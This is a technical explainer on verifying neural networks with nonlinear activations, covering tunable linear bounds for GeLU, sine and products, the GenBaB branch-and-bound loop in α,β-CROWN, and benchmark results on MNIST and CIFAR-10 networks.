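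The error of interval bound propagation falls only in proportion to the width, so it would need 40 equal pieces for the first property and about 4,000 for the second. Researchers in global optimization call the exponent of the width in the error the convergence order. The chord and the tangent have order 2, as do the standard relaxations in that field, according to *Convex Relaxations for Global Optimization Under Uncertainty Described by Continuous Random Variables* (2017).

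The order matters most near the minimum of h, where branch and bound tends to split the same neighbourhood repeatedly. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) calls this the cluster effect and reports that a method needs at least order 2 to overcome it. According to *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020), finding the minimum to within δ generally takes work polynomial in 1/δ for a method of order 1, but proportional to log(1/δ) for a method of order 2.

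The two-neuron example does not reach the logarithmic rate because h is zero everywhere, so no subdomain is easier to discard for being far from a minimum. In most networks h reaches its minimum at only a few points, and the verifier can discard subdomains far from them early. The logarithmic rate also assumes that each split shrinks the whole problem, but splitting one neuron's interval in a neural network may leave most of the others as wide as before.

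### What splits cost

If every path through the search needs k splits, the verifier ends with 2ᵏ subdomains. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* describes this as a search tree of exponentially increasing size, and notes that verifiers tighten the bounds after each split to slow the tree's growth.

The number of neurons that need cuts matters more than the number of cuts per neuron. In the example, cutting the input into four pieces gives four subdomains. Separately cutting each neuron's interval into the same four pieces gives 16 combinations. Four of them matter, six contain only a single input, and six contain none. The verifier uses the multipliers to discard the other 12, but this takes time for some of them. With ten such neurons and no narrowing, four pieces each would give about a million combinations.

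Splitting the input avoids this when the input has few coordinates. Halving the range of one pixel in a 784-pixel MNIST image hardly changes any neuron's interval, so verifiers of image classifiers usually split neurons.

This computation can be roughly compared with that of a run of gradient ascent. Let one unit be a backward pass for one bound together with its gradient, and suppose the verifier takes 20 steps for each bound it tunes. The network from the previous section has six hidden layers of 500 neurons, and recomputing all its intervals takes 5,000 passes per step. The property concerns one wrong label, and the intervals stay fixed after a split.

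| Work | Subdomains bounded | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Tune the output bound, intervals frozen | 1 | 20 |
| One split | 2 | 40 |
| 5 splits on every path | 62 | 1,240 |
| 10 splits on every path | 2,046 | 40,920 |
| Tune the output bound and all intervals | 1 | about 100,000 |
| 15 splits on every path | 65,534 | 1,310,680 |

Tuning the output bound takes half as much computation as one split, so a verifier should always do it first. Tuning all the intervals takes about as much as a full tree with 11 splits on each path. This comparison is crude, because passes for early layers are shorter and a GPU runs many passes at once. But it explains why it makes sense to tune the intervals once, before any split, and reuse them in every subdomain. This spreads the computation for tuning over thousands of subdomains, and each later split takes only 40 units.

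Tuning with intervals is also slow in practice. In the experiments of Kern and colleagues, 20 gradient steps per bound made α-CROWN about 195 times slower on the sigmoid network. On a CIFAR-10 network with GELU activations, the time rose from 13.6 to 19,465 seconds, a factor of about 1,400, and the number of proofs rose from 11 to 14. The steps alone would account for a factor of 20. The rest probably comes from recomputing the intervals and from the gradients.

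Subdomains can be very quick to process. On one of Wang and colleagues' ReLU networks, a verifier that solves a linear program for each subdomain took about 2.3 seconds per branch, while β-CROWN took about 0.6 milliseconds and explored about 200 times as many branches in a twentieth of the time.

A search that runs out of time still gives a valid lower bound on h over the whole box, which is the lowest bound among the remaining subdomains, as Wang and colleagues note. In the two-neuron example, a single cut at zero raises this bound from −0.398 to −0.283. The search can also end early by disproving the property. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) runs the real network on the input where the linear bound is lowest. If h is negative there, the property is false and no further split is necessary.

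## Adjustable bounds for GeLU, sine and products

The case table for sigmoid and tanh relies on a single change of curvature, from convex to concave at zero. Many networks contain functions without this shape. Transformers often use GeLU, some networks that represent images or scenes use the sine, and both Transformers and LSTMs multiply one neuron's value by another's. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with split multipliers, had no adjustable bounds for these three functions until Shi and colleagues derived them for GenBaB, which extends the verifier to general nonlinear functions.

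### GeLU

GeLU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The function is close to 0 for very negative z and close to z for large positive z, and its minimum is −0.170, at about z = −0.752. Its second derivative is φ(z)·(2 − z²), where φ is the normal density, so GeLU is convex between −√2 and √2 (about ±1.414) and concave elsewhere.

GeLU changes curvature at most once on an interval that lies on one side of zero, so Shi and colleagues reuse the rules for S-shaped functions on such intervals. At √2, GeLU changes from convex to concave, as tanh does at zero. At −√2, it changes from concave to convex, so the upper tangent points lie to the left of the lower ones.

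If the interval contains zero, the upper line is always the chord. The tangent at d crosses z = 0 at the height

GeLU(d) − d·GeLU′(d) = −d²·φ(d).

This is negative unless d = 0, while the curve passes through 0 there, so no tangent can be an upper line. The upper envelope therefore touches the curve only at the two endpoints, so it is the chord.

The lower line is tangent to the curve in its convex middle. As the tangent point moves right, the line falls at l and rises at u. The line is sound as long as it stays on or below the curve at both endpoints, so each endpoint sets a limit on the tangent point. A binary search finds each limit, and every tangent point between the two limits is sound. An endpoint that lies in the convex part is its own limit.

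On [−2, 2] the chord is 0.5·z + 0.954, and the lower tangent point can be anywhere from −1.181 to 1.181.

| Tangent point | Slope | Height of the line at −2 (curve: −0.05) | Height of the line at 2 (curve: 1.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.181 | −0.116 | −0.05 | −0.51 |
| −0.752 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.181 | 1.116 | −2.51 | 1.95 |

The range of slopes is slightly wider than the range from 0 to 1 that a ReLU's lower line allows.

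*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) uses a finer list of GeLU cases to prove the neuron ranges needed to run networks safely on encrypted data. It starts each tangent point at the midpoint of the interval, or at the nearest sound point if the midpoint is unsound. The resulting lines were significantly tighter than those of Shi and colleagues before tuning, but the difference was minimal after tuning. Kern and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind on a GeLU network for MNIST, where α-CROWN verified eight fewer images than their method before tuning and five fewer after.

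### Sine

The sine switches between convex and concave at every multiple of π, so a wide interval can contain many stretches of each. Shi and colleagues first test the chord. If it lies entirely below or above the curve, they use it as the lower or upper bound and do not tune it. They use a tangent line for any side that the chord cannot bound.

When the sine only rises or only falls on the interval and has at most one inflection point there, the rules for S-shaped functions apply. On [−1.5, 1.5], for example, the lower tangent point can be anywhere from −1.5 to −0.728 and the upper one anywhere from 0.728 to 1.5.

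Wider intervals need a different rule. On [0, 5π], the sine has troughs at 1.5π ≈ 4.712 and 3.5π ≈ 10.996, and the chord is the horizontal axis, which is neither a sound lower bound nor a sound upper bound. A lower line that touches the curve just before the first trough slopes downwards, so it needs checking only at the left endpoint, while one that touches just after the last trough slopes upwards and needs checking only at the right endpoint.

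| Tangent point | Slope | Where else the line meets the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4.493 | −0.217 | left endpoint |
| 4.712 | 0 | second trough |
| 10.996 | 0 | first trough |
| 11.215 | 0.217 | right endpoint |

The sound tangent points form two separate ranges in different periods of the sine, but the horizontal line at −1 is tangent at a point in each. This lets Shi and colleagues describe all the lines with one number. They shift both ranges into a common period, where they meet at 1.5π (about 4.712), so the number here runs from 4.493 to 4.931. Up to 4.712, the verifier uses it directly as the tangent point. Above 4.712, it adds 2π, so the tangent point jumps to the second trough, but the line doesn't jump because both troughs have the same tangent.

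The derivative jumps at the join, where the tangent point switches from the trough at d = 4.712 to the one at d = 10.996. At a trough, the line's height at z changes at the rate z − d as the tangent point moves. If the input that determines the bound lies between the troughs, gradient ascent moves the number towards the join from both sides and ends up near the horizontal line.

Upper lines follow the same rule, with peaks in place of troughs. On [0, 5π] their tangent points run from 0 to π/2 and from 4.5π to 5π. Their slopes cover the range from 1 to −1 because the curve is concave at both ends.

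Kern and colleagues bound the sine without separate cases by choosing a slope m and shifting the line. The sine has slope m at infinitely many points, but each peak of sin z − m·z differs from the previous one by 2π|m|, always in the same direction. The highest peak in the interval is therefore the first or the last, so the verifier only needs to check that peak and the two endpoints.

### Products

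A product xy has two inputs, so its bounds are planes. For x in [x₁, x₂] and y in [y₁, y₂], each of the four planes below comes from multiplying two non-negative distances from (x, y) to the edges of this box. The gap between the plane and xy equals the product of those distances.

| Plane | Gap to xy |
|---|---|
| Lower: y₁x + x₁y − x₁y₁ | (x − x₁)(y − y₁) |
| Lower: y₂x + x₂y − x₂y₂ | (x₂ − x)(y₂ − y) |
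| Upper: y₂x + x₁y − x₁y₂ | (x − x₁)(y₂ − y) |
| Upper: y₁x + x₂y − x₂y₁ | (x₂ − x)(y − y₁) |

Earlier work by Shi and others on Transformers had looked for the planes that enclose the least volume and found that the two lower planes tie, as do the two upper ones. Any weighted average of two sound planes is also sound, and it encloses the same volume. Shi and colleagues therefore turn the weight into a parameter between 0 and 1 and tune it on the final bound. With weights α and γ, the lower and upper planes are

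[αy₁ + (1 − α)y₂]·x + [αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂]·y − αx₁y₁ − (1 − α)x₂y₂

[γy₂ + (1 − γ)y₁]·x + [γx₁ + (1 − γ)x₂]·y − γx₁y₂ − (1 − γ)x₂y₁.

The GenBaB paper prints y₁ twice in the first bracket of the upper plane, apparently by mistake, so the slope in x does not change with γ. With x and y both in [0, 1] and γ = 1, the correct plane is x, but the printed formula gives 0, which is below xy. A verifier that used the printed formula could prove false properties. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) gives the correct interpolation.

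Tuning the weight can tighten the bound considerably. On the unit square, the two lower planes for xy are 0 and x + y − 1. Each alone gives a lower bound of −1 for the function xy − 0.5x − 0.5y. Their equal mixture, 0.5x + 0.5y − 0.5, cancels the linear terms and gives −0.5, the true minimum, which the function reaches at (0, 1) and (1, 0).

### Why products need more splits

The lower envelope on the unit square is the larger of the two lower planes, max(0, x + y − 1). Its largest error is 1/4, at the centre, where xy = 1/4 and both planes equal 0. The upper envelope, min(x, y), also has its largest error of 1/4 there. These errors can add up when a network contains several products. For xy − xy, which is zero everywhere, no choice of planes gives a lower bound above −1/2.

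Suppose the verifier splits x at 1/2. The lower planes are 0 and x + y/2 − 1/2 on the left half, and y/2 and x + y − 1 on the right half. The largest error on each half is 1/8, at the centre of that half. The split halves the error, whereas halving a narrow interval of a one-input function reduces the chord's error to about a quarter.

The difference arises because the largest error of a product is a quarter of the box's area, and splitting one factor only halves that area. Cutting the error fourfold requires splitting both factors, which creates four subdomains instead of two. Using 16 equal boxes cuts the error 16-fold, while using 16 equal pieces for a one-input function cuts its error roughly 256-fold once the pieces are narrow. Products of a neuron with itself are an exception, because one split narrows both factors.

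A transformer's attention layer computes a score for every pair of words by summing the products of two vectors' entries. Most of Liu and colleagues' models have a hidden size of 512, which means 512 products per score and 204,800 products in one layer for a 20-word sentence. Each product has a lower and an upper weight to tune.

### Turning the choice of plane into a ReLU

Liu and colleagues derive the same family of planes differently. The larger of two planes P and Q is P + ReLU(Q − P). Replacing the ReLU with its linear lower bound α(Q − P), where α is between 0 and 1, gives (1 − α)P + αQ. The weight on Q is therefore the slope that α-CROWN already tunes for ReLU networks, so methods for choosing that slope also apply here.

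One such method sets α to 0 or 1, depending on whether the range of Q − P extends further below or above zero. If the verifier computes this range from the separate intervals of x and y, as the paper's formulas do, the range is always symmetric about zero and extends by the area of the box in each direction. On the unit square, for example, x + y − 1 runs from −1 to 1. The rule can therefore favor one plane only if the verifier has a tighter range for Q − P, such as one from a backward pass on that difference. The program used in the paper's experiments probably had one, since the rule certified perturbations up to 1.8 times as large as fixed planes did on six-layer Transformers. Tuning α by gradient steps raised this to as much as 3.6 times.

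### Functions without bounds of their own

Like sigmoid and tanh, any one-input function that is not linear on an interval has at least one adjustable linear bound there. GeLU has exactly one when the interval contains zero, and sine has one or two. When only one bound is adjustable, the verifier uses the fixed chord for the other. A product has two adjustable bounds on every box, unless one factor is constant, which makes the product linear.

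A verifier also needs code for each function. α-CROWN has no lines for Swish, also called SiLU, which is z·σ(z) with the sigmoid σ. It breaks the function into simpler operations, and the natural way to do this is to bound the product of z and σ(z) as if the two factors were independent. On [−2, 2], σ(z) lies between 0.119 and 0.881. At z = 0, both lower planes for the product equal −0.762, even if the verifier uses the exact value σ(0) = 0.5. Every mixture of them also equals −0.762, so tuning the weight cannot help there. Swish itself is 0 at z = 0, and its tangent there is a sound lower line. After tuning, α-CROWN verified 47 of 100 images on a Swish network for MNIST, while Kern and colleagues verified 76 with lines for the whole function.

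For Swish, GeLU and Mish, no simple formula gives the points where the curve has a given slope, which their method, SLiR, needs to shift its lines. SLiR therefore prepares a substitute for the curve once, before tuning:

1. It covers the range of inputs with straight segments, each as long as possible while staying within about 0.0001 of the curve.
2. It shifts each segment until it is provably above the curve, or below it for the lower line. For this it needs only a Lipschitz constant, a cap on how steep the function can be. The cap limits how far the curve can rise between sampled points, and the program adds samples until the remaining uncertainty is small.
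3. At each tuning step, it finds the shift for the current slope by checking only the ends of the segments.

The first two steps take time but do not depend on the slope, so tuning the slope repeats only the third step. Kern and colleagues needed 154 lines of code for a set of functions that takes 1,340 lines in α-CROWN.

### Softmax and layer normalization

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. A verifier can bound it as a chain of exponentials, a reciprocal and a product. The exponential and the reciprocal of a positive number are both convex, so each has a fixed chord above and an adjustable tangent below. However, the chain ignores that the sum includes the numerator. With two scores in [−1, 1], the true weight is at most 0.881, but multiplying the largest exponential by the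 largest reciprocal gives 3.69.

It is unclear how much this hurts verification in practice. Shi and colleagues compared their verifier with the direct softmax bounds of Wei and others (2023) on three single-layer attention networks. Without any splits, their verifier verified more images on the two smaller networks (444 against 406 and 388 against 358, out of 500) but fewer on the largest (176 against 206). Liu and colleagues tune only the bounds on the products in attention and take their softmax bounds from earlier work.

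Their models also avoid the hard part of layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Without the division the operation is linear and needs no relaxation. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which proves that findings about a model's inner workings hold for a range of inputs, keeps the division and uses a fixed bound. After normalization, the n coordinates add up to 0 and their squares add up to at most n. If one coordinate is z, the others add up to −z, so their squares add up to at least z²/(n − 1). Together these conditions give

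|z| ≤ √(n − 1).

For n = 512 the bound is 22.61, although a normalized coordinate typically has size about 1. The bound has no parameter to tune, and because it is the same for every input region, splitting the neurons before the layer does not tighten it.

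## How GPU verifiers combine optimization and splitting

Tuning the tangent points leaves only one problem to solve, so a verifier should tune first and split only if the tuned bound is still negative. It can then tune again in every subdomain. α,β-CROWN works in this order on a GPU. Until 2023 it could split only ReLU neurons, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the report on an annual contest between verifiers. GenBaB removed that restriction, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still lists GenBaB as α,β-CROWN's method for splitting general nonlinear functions.

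### The GenBaB loop

The steps below follow Shi and colleagues' description. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, which documents a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, lists the attack in step 1 as a default setting.

1. The verifier looks for a real counterexample by running 100 gradient steps from each of 64 random starting points in the input box. If it finds one, the property is false and the run ends.
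2. It computes a pre-activation interval for every neuron and tunes the lines. If the bound on h is positive, the property holds and the run ends.
3. Otherwise it starts a pool of subdomains. The pool first contains one entry, the whole problem, which the verifier stores as a list of intervals.
4. It takes a batch of subdomains from the pool and chooses a neuron and a cut point p for each.
5. It makes two copies of each subdomain, with the cut neuron's interval [l, u] replaced by [l, p] in one and [p, u] in the other. It builds new lines for that neuron and adds a split multiplier for the new constraint.
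6. It tunes the lines and the multipliers together for a limited number of steps.
7. It discards every subdomain with a positive bound, returns the others to the pool and goes back to step 4.

The property holds if the pool becomes empty. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown". Shi and colleagues allowed 300 seconds for each property in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

The sigmoid network with the constant 1.28 needs one round of this loop. The initial run stops at a bound of −0.010. The verifier then cuts the first neuron's interval at 2 and tunes both halves. Both bounds become positive, so it discards the halves and the pool is empty.

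Real problems can fill the pool with many thousands of subdomains. Shi and colleagues keep the pool in the computer's main memory and load only the current batch onto the GPU, and their program adjusts the batch size to the GPU's memory. A list of intervals for 3,000 hidden neurons takes about 24 kilobytes in single precision, so a million subdomains would take about 24 gigabytes, more than the 11 gigabytes on their NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti.

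### How many optimization steps each problem gets

The GenBaB paper does not give the number of tuning steps, but published settings for α,β-CROWN do. The table compares the defaults with settings for two benchmarks, power flow and ACAS Xu. In the power-flow benchmark, a network plans the output of power plants, and the verifier checks the plan against physical constraints that contain sines, sigmoids and products. Its settings come from Zhouxing Shi's *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml*. ACAS Xu is a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Its settings, in the third column, come from MathWorks, which reproduces those published by the verifier's developers.

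| Setting | Default | Power flow | ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the initial run | 100 | 200 | none (run switched off) |
| Steps per batch of subdomains | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Subdomains in one batch | 64 | 64 | 1,000 |

At the default settings, tuning the two halves of one split takes as many steps as the initial run. The GPU reduces the waiting time by tuning 64 subdomains at once.

The ACAS Xu settings set a 10-step limit for the initial run but also switch that run off, so the verifier relies on processing many subdomains quickly. This suits a network with only five inputs, because the verifier can split the input box directly and each cut narrows the intervals of many neurons. Li and colleagues describe the same approach for neural controllers, where α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subdomains at once on a GPU. The power-flow settings favour longer tuning and splits on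 neurons.

These step counts are upper limits. By default, the verifier may stop early after 10 steps without improvement. The power-flow file raises this limit to 200, so early stopping has no effect there. The *Bound Options* documentation for auto_LiRPA, the library that computes the bounds, also lists criteria to stop tuning a subdomain once its bound is high enough. Otherwise the library keeps the parameters from the best step, since the bound can fall from one step to the next. To save time, it starts recording the best step only halfway through the run.

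The library's default optimizer is Adam, a variant of gradient ascent that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Each step moves a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate. MathWorks gives a default rate of 0.1 for the initial run and 0.01 for the lines during branch and bound, and both shrink by 2% per step. If the parameters are tangent points, the initial run can move each one by up to about 4.3 in total, but tuning a subdomain can move it by only about 0.32. The multipliers, with a rate of 0.05, can change by up to about 1.6.

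A subdomain could therefore benefit from starting with its parent's tangent points (a warm start). The paper and the lists of options do not specify whether GenBaB does this. The default rates are some evidence that it does, because a tangent point that started far from its best position could not reach it in 50 small steps. The power-flow settings are not evidence either way, since they use a higher rate in the subdomains (0.5) than in the initial run (0.2).

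Starting from the parent's lines is always sound, because a line that bounds the curve on an interval also bounds it on any part of that interval. If the verifier kept all the parent's lines and set the new multiplier to zero, the first bound on the subdomain would equal the parent's bound. But the cut neuron usually gets a new chord, which can make the first bound worse than the parent's until the multiplier increases.

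In one case in the sigmoid example, a warm start is slower. After the cut at 2, the best tangent point for the second neuron moves from 2.68 to 2.13 on the subdomain where z₁ is in [0, 2]. The table compares starting from the parent's value with starting fresh at the middle of the second neuron's interval.

| Starting tangent point | First bound on the subdomain | Tangent point where the bound turns positive | Steps needed at the default rate |
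|---|---|---|---|
| 2.68, from the parent | −0.010 | 2.53 | about 17 |
| 2, the midpoint | −0.021 | 2.07 | about 7 |

Optimization from either start proves the subdomain within 50 steps. In a network with thousands of neurons, though, one split may barely change most of the best tangent points, and a fresh start would discard all the tangent points the initial run found.

### Why the verifier recomputes only one interval

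In step 5 of the loop, the verifier changes only the cut neuron's interval. The other intervals remain valid because each subdomain is a subset of the inputs for which the verifier proved them.

This choice keeps each subdomain quick to process. In the earlier example with six hidden layers of 500 neurons, recomputing all the intervals once takes 5,000 backward passes, while 50 steps of tuning the output bound take 50. Shi and colleagues point out that each subproblem also uses the same amount of memory as an ordinary run of the network.

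With the other intervals fixed, a cut can affect the rest of the network only through the split multiplier. The multiplier removes the excluded inputs from the final minimization, as the earlier example of one cut neuron showed, but it cannot tighten the lines of later neurons.

A two-layer example shows how much this can lose. On the inputs [−2, 2], let

v = 5·tanh(x) − 5·tanh(x) and h = tanh(v) − tanh(v).

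Both v and h are zero everywhere. With the best lines in the first layer, the verifier proves that v lies in [−1.99, 1.99]. Suppose several cuts then narrow both first-layer intervals to [0, 1].

| Second-layer interval | Best bound on h |
|---|---|
| [−1.99, 1.99], kept from the initial run | −0.396 |
| [−0.41, 0.41], recomputed after the cuts | −0.010 |

The new first-layer lines already imply that v stays within [−0.41, 0.41]. But the second-layer envelopes for the old interval are 0.396 apart everywhere between −0.77 and 0.77, so this restriction doesn't improve the bound of −0.396 on h. Further cuts in the first layer can't improve it either, however well the verifier tunes its multipliers.

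It can still prove h > −0.1 by cutting v at −0.7 and 0.7, which gives a bound above −0.1 on each of the three pieces without any cut in the first layer. Cuts in early layers do not tighten the relaxations of later ones, so the loop depends on choosing the right neuron.

GenBaB makes cuts like these more effective when one value feeds several functions. Here v is the input to two tanh neurons, so one cut narrows the input interval of both. In an LSTM, the cell state (the network's running memory) likewise feeds both a tanh and a product. Shi and colleagues therefore define a split on the value rather than on the function that uses it.

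Verifiers can also recover some of the lost information without 5,000 passes. According to Wang and colleagues, tuning the intermediate intervals together with the multipliers generally gives better bounds than typical linear programming verifiers do. GenBaB leaves out this tuning for speed.

*Clip-and-Verify* narrows the intervals with linear bounds that the verifier has already computed and would otherwise discard. Some come from the failed attempt to bound h. If the verifier has shown that h(x) ≥ a·x + c, the property holds wherever the right-hand side is positive, so only inputs with a·x + c ≤ 0 still need a proof. Others are used with the cuts. If the verifier has a linear upper bound on z_j in terms of the input, the constraint z_j ≥ p excludes every input where that bound is below p.

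The untuned sigmoid example from the first section shows how strong the first kind of constraint can be. The box had x₁ in [1, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1], the constant was 1.4, and the failed bound was

h(x) ≥ −0.0895·x₁ + 0.3305·x₂ + 0.5584.

The right-hand side can be zero or negative only if x₁ ≥ 2.546 and x₂ ≤ −0.877. The remaining box has about 1.4% of the original area. On it, z₁ lies in [1.546, 2.123] and z₂ in [3.423, 4]. Even interval bound propagation now gives h ≥ 0.824 − 1.964 + 1.4 = 0.260, which proves the property without splitting or tuning. The effect is smaller when a box has hundreds of coordinates, because one linear constraint limits each coordinate much less.

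### How the lines determine the cuts

GenBaB uses the linear relaxation to choose both the cut point and the neuron.

Shi and colleagues choose the cut point p that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two pieces. Searching for p at every cut would be slow, so they precompute the results and store them in a lookup table. The table below shows the total area for tanh on [−1, 5], with the least-area lines on each piece.

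| Cut point | Total area between the lines |
|---|---|
| No cut | 5.07 |
| 2, the midpoint | 1.16 |
| 1.2, approximately the best | 0.61 |

Beyond 2 the curve is almost flat, so lines fit it well even on a long piece. Moving the cut left shortens the piece where the curve bends. The choice matters less for the sigmoid on an interval such as [0, 4], where the best cut, near 1.8, gives an area of 0.118 and the midpoint gives 0.124. For the sine on [−2, 3], Shi and colleagues find the best cut at 1.52, well away from the midpoint at 0.5.

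The table of cut points covers intervals with endpoints between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01, which gives about a million pairs of endpoints and takes 4 megabytes. A product has two inputs and therefore four endpoints, so its table uses coarser steps of 0.1 and still takes 800 megabytes. The verifier builds the tables once per network, which took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network, 55 for tanh, 82 for GeLU, 112 for sine and about 12 to 13 minutes for LSTMs and Vision Transformers. For each cut, it looks up the closest interval in the table, or cuts at the midpoint if there is no valid entry. When a value feeds several functions, the search for a cut point minimizes the sum of the areas between their bounds.

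Area has the same weakness for choosing a cut as for choosing a single line. It counts the gaps on both sides of the curve, but the backward pass for the output uses only one of the two lines for each neuron. The cut with the smallest total area may therefore not raise the bound most.

To choose the neuron, the verifier estimates the bound that each possible cut would give. Shi and colleagues call their estimate Bound Propagation with Shortcuts, or BBPS. For a cut of neuron j, it works as follows:

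1. Build new lines for neuron j on each piece. All other lines stay the same, because the other intervals do not change.
2. Use the stored coefficients from the later layers to find the new linear bound on h in terms of the layer that contains z_j.
3. Replace the inputs z of that layer directly by linear functions of x, which the verifier saved when it computed their intervals in the initial run.
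4. Take the minimum over the input box.

Step 3 is a shortcut, because an exact calculation would pass backwards through all the earlier layers. For an image network with 784 inputs and 3,000 hidden neurons, the saved functions take up only about 19 megabytes.

For example, in the sigmoid network with the constant 1.28, the bound before the cut is −0.010. The table gives the estimates for cutting either neuron at 2. When the second neuron is cut, the new upper line is a midpoint tangent.

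| Cut neuron | Estimate for the piece [0, 2] | Estimate for the piece [2, 4] |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.010 | 0.130 |
| Second | −0.621 | −0.035 |

By default, the verifier compares neurons by the lower of their two estimates, so it chooses the first neuron. This choice is right because cutting the first neuron proves the property, whereas cutting the second cannot improve the bound. The estimates are poor, however. The table predicts no improvement on the lower piece, where tuning raises the bound to 0.017. It also predicts a large loss for the second neuron, mainly because the calculation omits the split multiplier. A score only has to rank the neurons correctly, because the verifier computes proper bounds after the cut.

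BaBSR, an older score for ReLU networks, stops the backward pass one layer before the neuron being split and drops the linear terms instead of carrying them to the input. It takes less computation, but Shi and colleagues found the approximation often too crude for functions other than ReLU. MathWorks lists Shi and colleagues' method as the default for nonlinear splits and a BaBSR-like score as the faster, less accurate alternative.

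The verifier can also use the score only to shortlist neurons, then compute their actual bounds before choosing one. This filtering is off by default for nonlinear functions. Shi's power-flow settings turn it on, with 200 candidates instead of the general default of 3. The extra work makes sense when each split leads to 50 tuning steps on two subdomains, because a poor choice wastes all of them.

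### Other ways to combine lines and cuts

VeriNet, which Henriksen and Lomuscio introduced in 2020, also splits the neurons of sigmoid and tanh networks, but it uses a linear programming solver. The solver handles each cut as an ordinary constraint, so VeriNet does not need split multipliers and can detect an empty subdomain immediately. If every neuron has the same pair of lines in both methods, well-tuned multipliers can reach the same bound as the solver. The solver needs no gradient steps to find that bound, but VeriNet keeps the tangent points given by the least-area rule.

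A solver is also harder to run on many subdomains at once, and it can be hard to get access to one. VeriNet uses a commercial solver, FICO Xpress, which needs a licence for larger networks. FICO declined Shi and colleagues' application for an academic licence, so they could not run VeriNet on the convolutional MNIST networks or any of their CIFAR-10 networks.

In 2022, Haoze Wu and others extended the verifier Marabou to sigmoid networks with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The method starts with a loose relaxation, and the solver finds the lowest point of the relaxed problem. If that point is a spurious counterexample, meaning the real network satisfies the property there, the verifier tightens the relaxation near that input, but only for neurons whose relaxed output differs from the true curve. It then solves the problem again.

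In the sigmoid example with the constant 1.28, the tightest single-neuron relaxation has its lowest point at about x = (1.68, −1).

| Neuron | Input at that point | Relaxed output | Real output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.68 | 0.581 | 0.663 |
| Second | 2.68 | 0.936 | 0.936 |

Only the first neuron's output is wrong, so it is the only one to refine. Cutting its interval at 0.68 gives bounds of 0.018 and 0.069, which proves the property. The spurious counterexample provides both a useful neuron to split and a useful cut point, without a table or a score.

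This approach refines only neurons that have caused a failure, which keeps the number of pieces small. A spurious counterexample shows where the current relaxation is wrong, but not which correction will raise the bound most. When hundreds of neurons have wrong outputs at the same point, the verifier still needs a rule for choosing among them. GenBaB instead scores all the neurons it could split and tries to predict the improvement from each split.

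The method closest to GenBaB, presented at a neural network conference in 2022, also combines tuned bounds with branch and bound on sigmoid and tanh networks. It chooses which neuron to split by scoring how loose each neuron's relaxation is and how strongly the neuron affects the output. It reportedly improves on CROWN by up to 35%. CROWN neither tunes its bounding lines nor splits intervals, so this figure combines the gains from tuning and splitting.

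The 2023 workshop version of GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues described in *Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound*, allowed any number of pieces per cut. The version that Shi and colleagues published in 2025 always makes two. This loses little, because two successive cuts of the same neuron give three pieces, and the verifier can skip the second cut on any piece that it has already proved. MathWorks still lets users choose the number of pieces, with two as the default.

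By 2026, α,β-CROWN also used cutting planes, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that every real input satisfies but that excludes part of the relaxation. It can involve several neurons, so it can express facts that single-neuron lines miss, such as that two neurons with the same input have equal outputs. The verifier's two cutting-plane methods are GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. auto_LiRPA lists GCP-CROWN as a form of bound propagation that accepts general cutting planes, so the verifier can add them without calling a linear programming solver for each subdomain.

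## How much each technique has added in experiments

Measuring how much each technique adds takes at least three runs on the same networks: one with fixed lines, one with tuned lines, and one with tuned lines plus splits. Shi and colleagues did all three when they tested GenBaB, and their results are the main evidence.

### The three runs

The first run uses plain CROWN with fixed lines, the second uses α,β-CROWN with splitting switched off, and the third uses GenBaB. GenBaB starts by tuning the lines as in the second run, so it proves everything that tuning alone proves. Subtracting the second run's count from GenBaB's gives the number of proofs that needed a split.

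Shi and colleagues took eight sigmoid and tanh networks for MNIST, and the test images, from earlier studies. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks themselves on adversarial examples, using ε = 1/255 for both training and verification. They explain that without such training, formal verification would be possible only at a much smaller ε. Each run used one NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, and branch and bound was limited to 300 seconds per CIFAR-10 image.

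The CIFAR-10 tests also excluded every image that plain CROWN could prove and every image for which an attack found a counterexample, then used the first 100 of the rest. Fixed lines therefore score zero on these networks, and a count of 28 means 28 of 100 hard images. The paper does not say how many images the filter removed, so readers cannot convert the counts into shares of the whole test set.

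### Eight MNIST networks

In the table, 6×100 means six layers of 100 neurons. The last column counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier can verify more images than that.

| Network | ε | Fixed lines | Tuned lines | Tuned lines and splits | Limit from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 0.015 | 53 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 0.012 | 63 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
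| Sigmoid 9×100 | 0.015 | 49 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 0.014 | 65 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 0.006 | 18 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh 6×200 | 0.002 | 24 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh 9×100 | 0.006 | 44 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Tanh, convolutional | 0.005 | 55 | 69 | 75 | 98 |
| Total of 800 | | 371 | 553 | 585 | 766 |

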